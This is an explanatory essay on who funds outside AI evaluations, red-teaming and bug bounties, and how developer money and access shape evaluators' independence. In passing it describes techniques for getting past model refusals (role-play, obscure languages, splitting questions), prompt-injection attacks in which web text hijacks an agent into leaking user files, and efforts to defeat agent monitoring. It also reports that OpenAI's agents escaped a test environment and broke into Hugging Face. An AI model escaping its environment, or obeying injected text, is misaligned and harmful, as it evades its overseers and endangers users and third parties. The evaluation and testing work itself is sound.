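# Developer funding of independent AI safety research and outside red-teaming, and its effect on independence

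## Outside testing of AI systems and who pays for it

Companies that build AI models (developers), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test their models before releasing them and also let outsiders (evaluators) do some of the testing. Evaluators range from a hobbyist who reports one flaw for a reward to a government institute with more than a hundred technical staff. Some take money from developers, while others refuse it and rely on donations or public funds. Nearly all still need something from the developer, such as early access to the model, internal documents or free computing power.

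Outside testing exists because the company that sells a new AI model holds most of the information about the model's dangers. Developers usually release a model with a "system card", a report they write themselves on its abilities and risks. Outside testing is meant to give readers more reliable evidence than the developer's own account, but the developer often chooses the tester, sets the timetable and pays for the testing.

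### What the outsiders do

In a hypothetical example, a developer is about to release a model, M, that writes software and answers questions about biology. In the system card, the developer claims that M lacks the virology knowledge to help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen, that M refuses requests for such help in any case, and that staff monitor M's use inside the company for signs of trouble.

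*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it. An evaluation of M would test the virology claim. The evaluator might give M a virology exam and ask biologists to judge how much the answers would help a novice. The evaluator would probably ask for a "helpful-only" version of M, which the developer has trained to answer every request, because refusals would otherwise hide M's knowledge of virology.

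Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. M's red team would leave its refusals on and try to get past them by using role-play, writing in obscure languages, or splitting a forbidden question into several harmless-looking ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this kind of stress test from sessions in which experts try a model on realistic tasks from their own field and score its help. A bug bounty is a developer's standing offer to pay anyone who reports a qualifying flaw.

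Checking the claim about monitoring requires an audit, which is a check of a company's claims and practices against set criteria, using non-public information. M's auditor would read the monitoring logs, interview the people who run the system, and confirm that the company shipped the version it tested. Brundage and colleagues concede that auditing, in their full sense of the term, does not yet exist for leading AI companies.

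Safety research studies general questions about AI models and does not assess M itself. A university group might use M to study why trained refusals fail, or whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The results could also apply to M's successors and competitors.

People in the field use these terms loosely, and one engagement can cover several of the activities, but the differences between them affect how much a reader has to trust the tester. A red team that breaks through a model's refusals has found an attack that the developer or another team can repeat. A team that finds nothing has shown much less because, as Brundage and colleagues note, the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. How much a clean result shows therefore depends largely on how hard the team looked, which outsiders can rarely see.

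Developers also hire outsiders to supplement their own staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists "supplementation" among the functions of outside assessment, and says it has less to do with evaluating safety claims than with adding expertise or capacity. This work may well make a model safer, but it does little to give the public a second opinion.

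### Where the money and the models come from

The most direct source of funding is the developer. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for its models. It says that some decline and that payment never depends on the results.

Philanthropy is the main alternative to developer funding. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do without supervision, takes no money from AI companies. Its listed donors include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. Its budget has grown quickly, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months.

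Governments also pay for testing, mostly through their own institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and the United States runs a smaller body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Public money also reaches private evaluators such as METR, which gets some of its funding from the British institute and has a contract to give technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

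Developers also provide support that never appears as income. Running a large model through thousands of test tasks is expensive, and developers can waive the charge. METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens"; tokens are the small units of text by which developers meter the use of their models. Early access to an unreleased model is worth even more, because only the developer can supply it.

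In practice, funding comes from a mix of sources. In October 2023, four developers and a group of philanthropists put up more than $10 million for an AI Safety Fund to support independent researchers, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). Three years later, Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluators who would work inside the company, and was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

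How long funding lasts matters as well as where it comes from. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which focuses mainly on Africa, argues that project grants can produce good individual evaluations but cannot sustain a permanent team to track a model across updates. An evaluator that must find a new grant every year is poorly placed to refuse a developer's offer, whoever paid for its last project.

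### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator can be independent in one sense but not in others, so arguments about whether an evaluator is "independent" often go wrong.

An evaluator is financially independent if it receives no income that the developer it evaluates can give or withdraw. Accenture is not financially independent of Anthropic. Anthropic pays for the evaluation and also works with another part of Accenture to sell Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. This is a conflict of interest because it gives the evaluator a reason to prefer one finding over another, whether or not the evaluator acts on that reason. The conflict is not evidence that Accenture's staff will bias a report.

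An unpaid evaluator may still lack editorial independence, the power to publish findings without the developer's approval. METR took no fee for its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information (METR, 2026).

Independence of access is the hardest kind to get. Evaluators without it have access dependence, meaning they rely on a developer's goodwill for models, information or computing credits, even if no money changes hands. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio got four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model before its release, one fewer than SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation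 often needs at least 20 business days.

The depth of access varies as much as its length. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and "white-box" access lets the evaluator inspect its internal numbers. Access to training data, source code and company records is separate from all three. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get the same access as any paying customer, and only a select few get earlier or deeper access. Unlike a car-safety laboratory, which can buy the cars it tests, an evaluator cannot buy an unreleased model. Even a rich evaluator therefore has to stay on good terms with the company, and METR has acknowledged that its access and free computing give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

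An evaluator's personal independence depends on whether they own shares in the developer, have worked there or hope to, or have friends on its staff. METR disclosed in one evaluation that some of the people directly involved had close personal relationships with AI company employees, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some AI company employees. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names two METR researchers who came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

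People also move from outside research to AI developers, partly for the pay. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, compares median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000 for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics with an entry-level economist's job at Anthropic that pays nearly three times as much. An evaluator who wants such a job has a reason to soften criticism of the developer, even if the developer pays for none of the testing. Evaluators with no such ties would be hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the people they assess.

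METR appears so often in these examples partly because it publishes its ties. Evaluators that disclose nothing may look cleaner and be no freer.

### How large the field is

The best available count comes from Brundage and his 47 co-authors, who put specialised evaluation capacity worldwide at "only a few hundred full-time employees" as of December 2025. Their approximate figures are 21 to 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research (which tests models for deception and was a nonprofit at the time of their survey), and over 100 technical staff at the British institute. Several authors work for the organisations they counted and want the field to grow, though a low count does not make them look good.

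Nobody seems to have published a newer headcount for the whole field. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, estimated in September 2026 that the field had a few dozen organisations. Funding has grown faster than hiring. METR's chief executive has said it struggles to find enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each, though "AI safety" covers far more than outside evaluation.

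Capacity for outside testing is also concentrated in a few rich countries. The eight organisations that founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards were all in the United States or Britain. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no body assessing AI for African conditions that combined its own computing resources, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's AI safety institute came closest, lacking only the computing resources.

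Outside testing is still voluntary almost everywhere. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with evaluators, Google DeepMind used outsiders but usually didn't name them, and Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to obtain independent evaluations, provided they can find qualified evaluators. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that, from January 2028, the law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries.

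Until then, evaluators and developers settle terms case by case, in contracts that outsiders rarely see. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the developer controls the terms whether it pays an evaluator or only invites one in. That seems right on present evidence. An invited evaluator can refuse the fee, but it cannot set its own deadline or make the company show it anything.

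### From GPT-4 to embedded evaluators

Outside testing before release became a regular practice at OpenAI with GPT-4 in 2023. That September a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, announced that it would become a separate organisation, now METR. In 2024 governments set up an international network of AI safety institutes, partly to run tests together. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recounts that by the spring of 2026 METR had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single risk report, and that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Under the pressure that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to embed outside evaluators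 with access like an employee's, and later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent auditors or evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments. Apollo's team of six will stay four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the access fell short of what OpenAI had promised in September.

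None of these programmes settled how to fund outside testing. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). His question raises the issues of whether developers should pay for outside scrutiny of their own products and how payment affects the credibility of the findings. A paid red team may find a flaw in a model that the developer then fixes, which is reason enough to hire the team, but its report that the model is safe may deserve much less belief.

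## Arguments for and against developers paying their own critics

### The case for payment

An AI model can harm people who never bought it or agreed to its release. The developer creates that risk and profits from the product, so the developer should pay to measure the risk. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", in which developers would have to pay for oversight by private regulators that governments license and hold to account. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that a company whose research might kill everyone should bear the burden of proving that it won't, and that evaluators shift this burden onto the public.

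Under the principle, developers should bear the cost, but they need not pay evaluators directly. A tax on developers that funded a government laboratory would satisfy it just as well as a fee to an evaluator.

Paying critics also serves developers' own interests, because outsiders catch flaws that staff miss and a developer can only fix the flaws it knows about. NPR reports that outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and think of new ways to probe a model. OpenAI gave a similar reason in November 2026, saying that its embedded assessors could "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro. Most testing still happens in-house. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classed 68% as internal.

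The ControlAI adviser replies that outsiders who come from the same companies and social circles will share the insiders' biases and test for the same things. This objection has some force against evaluators who hire former developer staff, but less against a virologist who knows things the developer doesn't. Lack of money may also not be the main obstacle to reporting flaws. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) says that many flaws go unreported because researchers lack legal protection and there is no system for distributing findings. Researchers who fear a lawsuit need a developer's promise not to sue more than they need payment.

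The third argument is that paying testers is only fair, because testing is skilled work that benefits the developer, and a rich company should not take such work for free. The closest published argument is again in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, which objects that evaluators use taxpayers' and donors' money to test the companies' products for free while the companies give up almost nothing in return. The paper suggests that the evaluations should perhaps stop, not that developers should start paying for them.

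Whether free testing is unfair to the evaluator depends on whom it serves. ITPro reports that Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, will help debug models during training, and that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. That is consulting, which is normally paid. METR, however, writes for the public and refuses fees because it wants readers to believe its reports, so it is hard to call its unpaid work exploitation.

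The last argument for developer funding is that other sources are too small to pay for the testing needed. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. They suggest that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting several weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous access with specialised checks several million dollars a year.

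Part of this argument is weaker now, because METR's recent funding commitments would cover dozens of the deeper audits. But METR is unusually well known. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the field's funding comes from a small set of recurring donors, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance. An evaluator without support from those funders may still have no offer except a developer's fee.

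### The case against payment

The usual objection is that evaluators who want to keep a client will soften their findings. Koivula and Tlaie recall the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research on financial auditing that found such incentives bias results towards what management wants. This can happen without anyone lying, since a tester may describe a worrying result as "limited" or stop looking a day early. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping" and note that bias towards a client can be unconscious. They want fees that do not depend on the result, but think this is not enough, because the evaluator may still believe that its next contract depends on what it finds.

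Defenders of payment can answer that an evaluator depends on its reputation, and Brundage and colleagues agree that auditors' reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. Arthur Andersen's case makes this argument less reassuring, since the firm also had a reputation to protect when it approved Enron's misleading accounts.

 Reputation punishes a soft report only if the flaw later surfaces and someone traces it back to the tester.

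A better defence of payment is that evaluators who refuse it still depend on developers for access. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* reports that insiders told its author they could not criticise AI companies in public without losing access. Those insiders are anonymous, but Brundage and colleagues describe the same incentive. Job prospects can create pressure too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points to METR's November assessment of Anthropic, where one of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job. Developers can also influence what evaluators hear. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Unpaid evaluators are therefore under pressure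 as well, but a fee still gives the developer one more thing to withdraw.

A funder can also shape what the public learns by choosing the questions, even if it never interferes with the findings. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that current incentives favour dramatic tests of what a model can do over tests of what it tends to do. A finding that a model can scheme or hack brings the evaluator attention, and it also suits the developer because it makes the model sound powerful. Developers can promote such findings through the access they grant and the results they feature in system cards. If Leicht is right, developers will sometimes welcome alarming results, which qualifies the worry that their funding leads critics to soften findings.

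Questions can also be too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that OpenAI's embedded assessors had "very narrow scopes to their access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company technically keep a promise while leaving critical risks unexamined.

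One reply is that evaluators can disclose what they were unable to assess. Under terms that thezvi reproduces, Apollo's reports on OpenAI will list the questions Apollo could not assess. This helps with questions Apollo tried to answer, but less with questions nobody proposed. Another reply is that donors also steer research. Leicht observes that many prominent evaluators share funders with the supposedly independent policy groups that campaign for more evaluation. If a few like-minded foundations replaced developers as funders, they would still steer research, but in a different direction.

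Critics also argue that outside scrutiny gives developers a reputation they have not earned. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". He mainly criticizes indirect funding from billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities behind evaluators, but the argument applies more strongly to direct fees. His test, taken from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the ties would trust the assessment materially less.

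Developers can gain this credit even from work the tester never called an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that its early tests with OpenAI and Anthropic were informal pilots and that it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments.

Supporters of outside verification openly acknowledge that it benefits companies' reputations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that companies would opt in "to earn a trusted signal". Paying for such a signal is acceptable if the company can fail the test and the public would hear about it. A degree has value even though students pay tuition, because universities fail some of them. The signal does harm when readers trust it more than the test justifies.

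The objection that private money displaces public money is the least developed of the four. If developers pay for testing, a government may decide that the problem is being handled and spend nothing. The published versions mostly concern political effort, not budgets. The ControlAI adviser claims that voluntary evaluations draw people away from campaigning for binding rules. Leicht worries that each time an alarming result is followed by an ordinary release, people learn to ignore the next one.

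A reader who replied to the ControlAI essay argued the opposite, that existing evaluators make legislation easier because lawmakers only have to make a working practice compulsory. Later events fit that reply somewhat better. Illinois passed its audit requirement after several years of voluntary testing, and Britain funds a large public institute while developers pay for their own tests. Neither fact shows what governments would have done without the private money. Public and private money also mix. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a $10.9 million AI safety programme at the US National Science Foundation as a partnership with Open Philanthropy, a large private funder.

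### Paying without choosing

Even if the arguments about risk, outside expertise, fair wages and scarce funds show that developers should pay their critics, none of them shows that developers should choose which critics to pay. Learner drivers, for example, pay for their driving test but do not choose the examiner.

Koivula and Tlaie accept the first claim and reject the second. They want developers to supply most of the money and a common fund to select and pay the assessors. Under Hadfield's proposal, developers would also pay, but only regulators licensed by a government. The main complaint in AI Frontiers is that licensing alone would not stop developers from looking for the most lenient verifier, because under the leading American proposals they would typically select and pay their own from the licensed list. The essay proposes mandatory insurance, so that insurers would have their own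 capital at risk if the assessment was wrong.

Comparisons with other industries often group different arrangements together. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that drug companies do not get the final say on their clinical trials and that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But a drug company usually pays for its trials and a regulator judges the results, whereas a public company both hires and pays its auditor, as Enron did with Andersen. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

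Anyone who thinks developers should choose their evaluators as well as pay them needs a separate argument for the choosing. The most plausible one is security, because an evaluator with deep access could leak a developer's secrets or carry them to a competitor that it also tests. That is a good reason to let the developer object to a particular person or demand strict controls, but not to let it draw up the shortlist. A defender might instead argue that the developer knows its model best and so knows which tester would be most useful. That is true when the developer wants help finding bugs. But when the public wants to know whether to believe the developer, the same knowledge lets the company pick a tester with little skill in the areas where the model is weak.

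Much of the case against developers paying their critics is a case against developers choosing them. An evaluator has reason to soften its findings for a developer to win the next contract only if that developer awards it, and a developer can steer the research only if it controls the questions. Having someone else choose the evaluator would not remove the worry about displacement, or the evaluator's dependence on the developer for access to the model. Readers therefore need to know both who paid the evaluator and who chose it. *Audit Cards* (2025), a checklist for reporting on AI audits, has separate items for the criteria used to select the auditors and for whether the audited organisation had paid them before.

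### How much to believe a clean report

A tester with a conflict of interest can still give readers useful information. In an example with invented numbers, 20 of every 100 new models have a serious flaw, and testers never raise a false alarm, so all 80 sound models get a clean report. A good tester finds and reports a serious flaw 80% of the time, so it catches 16 of the 20 flawed models and passes the other 4. Readers then see 84 clean reports, of which 4 are wrong, so a model with a clean report has a 4.8% chance of a serious flaw.

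Suppose the tester still finds 16 flaws but describes 6 of them too mildly to seem serious. It then reports only 10 of the 20 serious flaws, or 50%, and 10 of the 90 clean reports are wrong.

| Chance that the tester finds and reports a serious flaw | Flawed models reported | Flawed models passed | Chance of a serious flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 11.1% |
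| 0% | 0 | 20 | 20% |

If 20% of models are flawed and *d* is the chance that the tester finds and reports a flaw when there is one, the chance that a model with a clean report is flawed is 0.2(1 − *d*) / [0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8].

The compromised test is still useful. It cuts the risk from 20% to 11.1%, and someone who threw the report away because the developer paid for it would lose that information. But readers who assume they have the 80% tester will believe the risk is 4.8% when it is 11.1%. A hospital willing to accept a 5% risk would then buy a model it should have rejected.

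Too little time could also lower the figure from 80% to 50%, since an honest tester with four days instead of twenty might miss the same six flaws as a biased one. A clean report from a tester who takes no money from the developer therefore may not deserve much belief.

If testers never raised false alarms, a report of a serious flaw would be conclusive no matter who paid for it. Testers do make mistakes, and Leicht's point about dramatic findings is a reason to check alarming claims about capabilities too. But a paid tester who reports something that embarrasses its client is usually more believable because the client paid.

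If the developer can suppress a bad report, readers who know that a test took place and that a report was due can still infer the result. The developer would have published a clean report, so a missing one must be bad. In the example, this means the model is certainly flawed, and the developer has hidden only what the flaw is. Published clean reports are exactly as informative as they would be if the developer could not suppress bad ones.

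A developer's silence is much harder to interpret when outsiders do not know whether a test took place, because a model with a buried report looks the same as one that nobody tested. The silence should still make readers more suspicious, but how much more depends on how often developers commission tests, which readers do not know. Legitimate reasons for keeping a report secret make silence even harder to interpret. A developer could also hire several testers in secret and publish only a clean report. That report would look like any other but be weaker evidence, because a flawed model would have had several chances to pass.

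Announcing a test in advance makes suppression harder. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named all four assessors before they had published any results, so readers will notice if a report never comes. Apollo's terms also cover omissions within a report. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and if it declines to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards already provide. These measures don't help with tests that developers never announce. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* could map only what evaluators and funders had disclosed, so its count would miss any test that a developer had kept secret.

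## Bug bounties and contests for outside hackers

In a bug bounty, testers decide for themselves whether to take part. Hackers earn money only if they report something, so they are unlikely to play down a finding to please the developer and, if anything, have a reason to exaggerate. The developer's influence comes through the rules, because it decides which flaws count, grades each report, sets the payment and usually controls when the public hears about the flaw.

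Software companies ran bounties long before chatbots existed. Google has paid outsiders to report flaws in its websites since November 2010. Those programmes dealt with security, but AI systems can also have safety flaws. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which hosts bounties for developers, distinguished the two at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). She said that AI security protects AI systems from the outside world, while AI safety protects the outside world from AI. A stolen password is therefore a security problem, while a model that helps someone make a weapon is a safety problem, even if all of its software works as intended.

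### One report's path through a bounty

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for prompt injection attacks that work at least half the time. In such an attack, text on a web page might take over ChatGPT's agent, which browses and acts for its user, and make it hand over the user's private files. The programme also covers other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls.

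OpenAI's public bounty programme excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do something its developer wants it to refuse. In the rules of its older security bounty, OpenAI argues that safety problems in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two more reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who performs it, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid.

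Duplicates are a real problem, but the argument about sessions is weaker, because someone who gets a model's help with a pathogen can harm people who have never used the model. The security researcher Chema Alonso argues in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) that a jailbreak gives more power to any attacker who can reach a vulnerable model.

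OpenAI and Anthropic both run private bounties for jailbreaks, which also shows that such bounties can work. They pay for "universal" jailbreaks, single techniques that work on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required hackers to find one prompt that made the model answer five fixed biology questions without triggering its moderation system. Because the questions are fixed, a grader can tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

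A hacker who thinks the scope is too narrow can do little about it. OpenAI will consider flaws outside that scope case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix. It directs people with ordinary jailbreaks to an unpaid feedback form. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty and provides an email address for reporting them.

The public programmes are open to most people who follow the rules, though Anthropic bars anyone on a sanctions list or living in a country under American sanctions. The private programmes, which deal with the most dangerous capabilities, are much more selective. Applicants to OpenAI's biology bounty submit their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI picks the participants. Anthropic also reviews applications to its jailbreak bounty. Neither company describes an appeal process for applicants it rejects.

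Successful applicants must then accept strict confidentiality terms before they start. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) requires every participant to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards, or any jailbreak, including one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely. OpenAI also requires a non-disclosure agreement for its biology bounty.

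A hacker in a public programme who finds a prompt injection can start writing the report immediately. Anthropic's security bounty requires reproducible steps and a working demonstration, and Anthropic may close a false or theoretical report that came from an automated scanner or an AI model. AI has made bad reports easy to write. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving many unreliable reports, some of them AI-generated, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

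Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. A hacker who is told that someone else reported a flaw first has no way to check. A report can also be treated as a duplicate of the developer's own work. While Anthropic was overhauling the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool, it warned hackers that it would probably close new reports about the prompts as duplicates if the overhaul was going to fix the flaw anyway.

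During triage, staff first read a report and decide whether the flaw is real and who should deal with it. OpenAI's safety and security teams triage reports themselves and can move a report from one bounty to the other. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a security report within three business days, but keeps "sole discretion" over whether a vulnerability exists.

For most findings in OpenAI's security bounty, the first severity rating comes from a standard list kept by Bugcrowd, the company that hosts the programme. OpenAI can change the rating as it sees fit, but promises a detailed explanation if it lowers one. SecurityWeek reports that the safety bounty follows the same rules, with several additions. A hacker who disagrees with a rating can argue with the triage team or ask the platform to mediate, though platforms cannot make a developer pay.

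Jailbreaks are harder to rate than software flaws. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Graders score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easily an attacker could discover it. The scores add up to a provisional level, which Anthropic may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they did not already have is rated 0 without further scoring.

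Anthropic illustrates this with a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real vulnerability from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious at the time if no other tool could have found Log4Shell, but it would score zero today because every scanner now detects that vulnerability.

A published scale at least gives hackers something to cite when they argue their case, but Anthropic's would be a poor basis for rewards. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if it is already public. That makes sense as a measure of danger, but if rewards followed the scale, a hacker who kept a jailbreak confidential could earn less than one who made it public. Anthropic set no rewards when it announced the scale.

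If the developer accepts the report, it decides what to pay. The maximum rewards that make headlines are a poor guide to what a typical hacker gets. OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500, but Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found that it paid an average of $500 for the two flaws it rewarded in its first few days. OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 417 flaws by then, and its average over the previous three months was $590.95.

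In November 2026 OpenAI raised its base security rewards to up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Bonuses multiply the base. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* describes OpenAI's example of an exceptional flaw, where the hacker gets a multiplier of 1.30 for testing a recent feature, 1.15 for a high-quality report, and another for loyalty to the programme. The total is $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15. OpenAI has not said that anyone has received this much. Before the increase, it paid the firm Parameter Labs $5,000 for a flaw that let outsiders read private chats.

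The loyalty bonus can reduce hackers' independence by creating some of the attachment to a client that bounties otherwise avoid. A hacker who has reached the top tier has more to lose by falling out with OpenAI than a newcomer does.

The developer also decides whether and when to fix a flaw. OpenAI promises to fix confirmed vulnerabilities "in a timely manner", and Anthropic promises to act promptly "to the extent feasible", but hackers cannot enforce either promise. Anthropic's rules also forbid hackers to demand payment as a condition of disclosing a flaw, so they cannot withhold details to negotiate a higher payment.

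The final step is disclosure. OpenAI's security rules require the hacker to keep the flaw confidential until OpenAI authorises its release, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish security flaws, but they must wait for its written confirmation. A hacker who publishes earlier may lose both the reward and the company's promise not to sue. OpenAI keeps a disclosure page for flaws that get an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and credits their reporters on request.

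### What the programmes pay for

The table compares the main programmes that cover AI products. The security bounties for ordinary software flaws at OpenAI and Anthropic are separate.

| Programme | Scope | Maximum reward | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls; no jailbreaks | $7,500 | After OpenAI authorises it, with a 90-day aim under the security bounty's rules |
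| OpenAI Bio Bounty, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Universal jailbreaks, mainly on biology | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after repair |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program, October 2025 | Security exploits in AI products; no jailbreaks | $30,000 | After reasonable notice to Google |
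| Microsoft Copilot bounty, 2025 | Security flaws in Copilot | $30,000 | After time for Microsoft to repair the flaw |

Rewards for jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic's maximum rose from $15,000 in its first expanded programme to $25,000 for a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then to $35,000. OpenAI doubled its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. The November increase applied to OpenAI's security bounty, which now has a base reward of $30,000 for a critical flaw, four times the safety bounty's maximum of $7,500 at launch.

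Google also pays more for flaws that resemble traditional security problems. According to Particle News, it offers base rewards of up to $20,000 for making a flagship product take a harmful action, such as unlocking a smart lock, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. The limit for stealing a model is $5,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products in the two years before it started the separate AI programme. More recently, SecurityWeek has reported that Google is restructuring its bounties to favour complex flaws in how software handles memory, and that it has temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source programme.

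These amounts reflect how easily developers can define and repair a flaw, as well as how dangerous they think it is. When a flaw exposes one customer's data, it is clear who should fix it and usually how. If a model gives thousands of users slightly bad medical advice, no hacker can reduce that to a single bug, and none of these programmes would normally pay for reporting it.

### The hacker's sum

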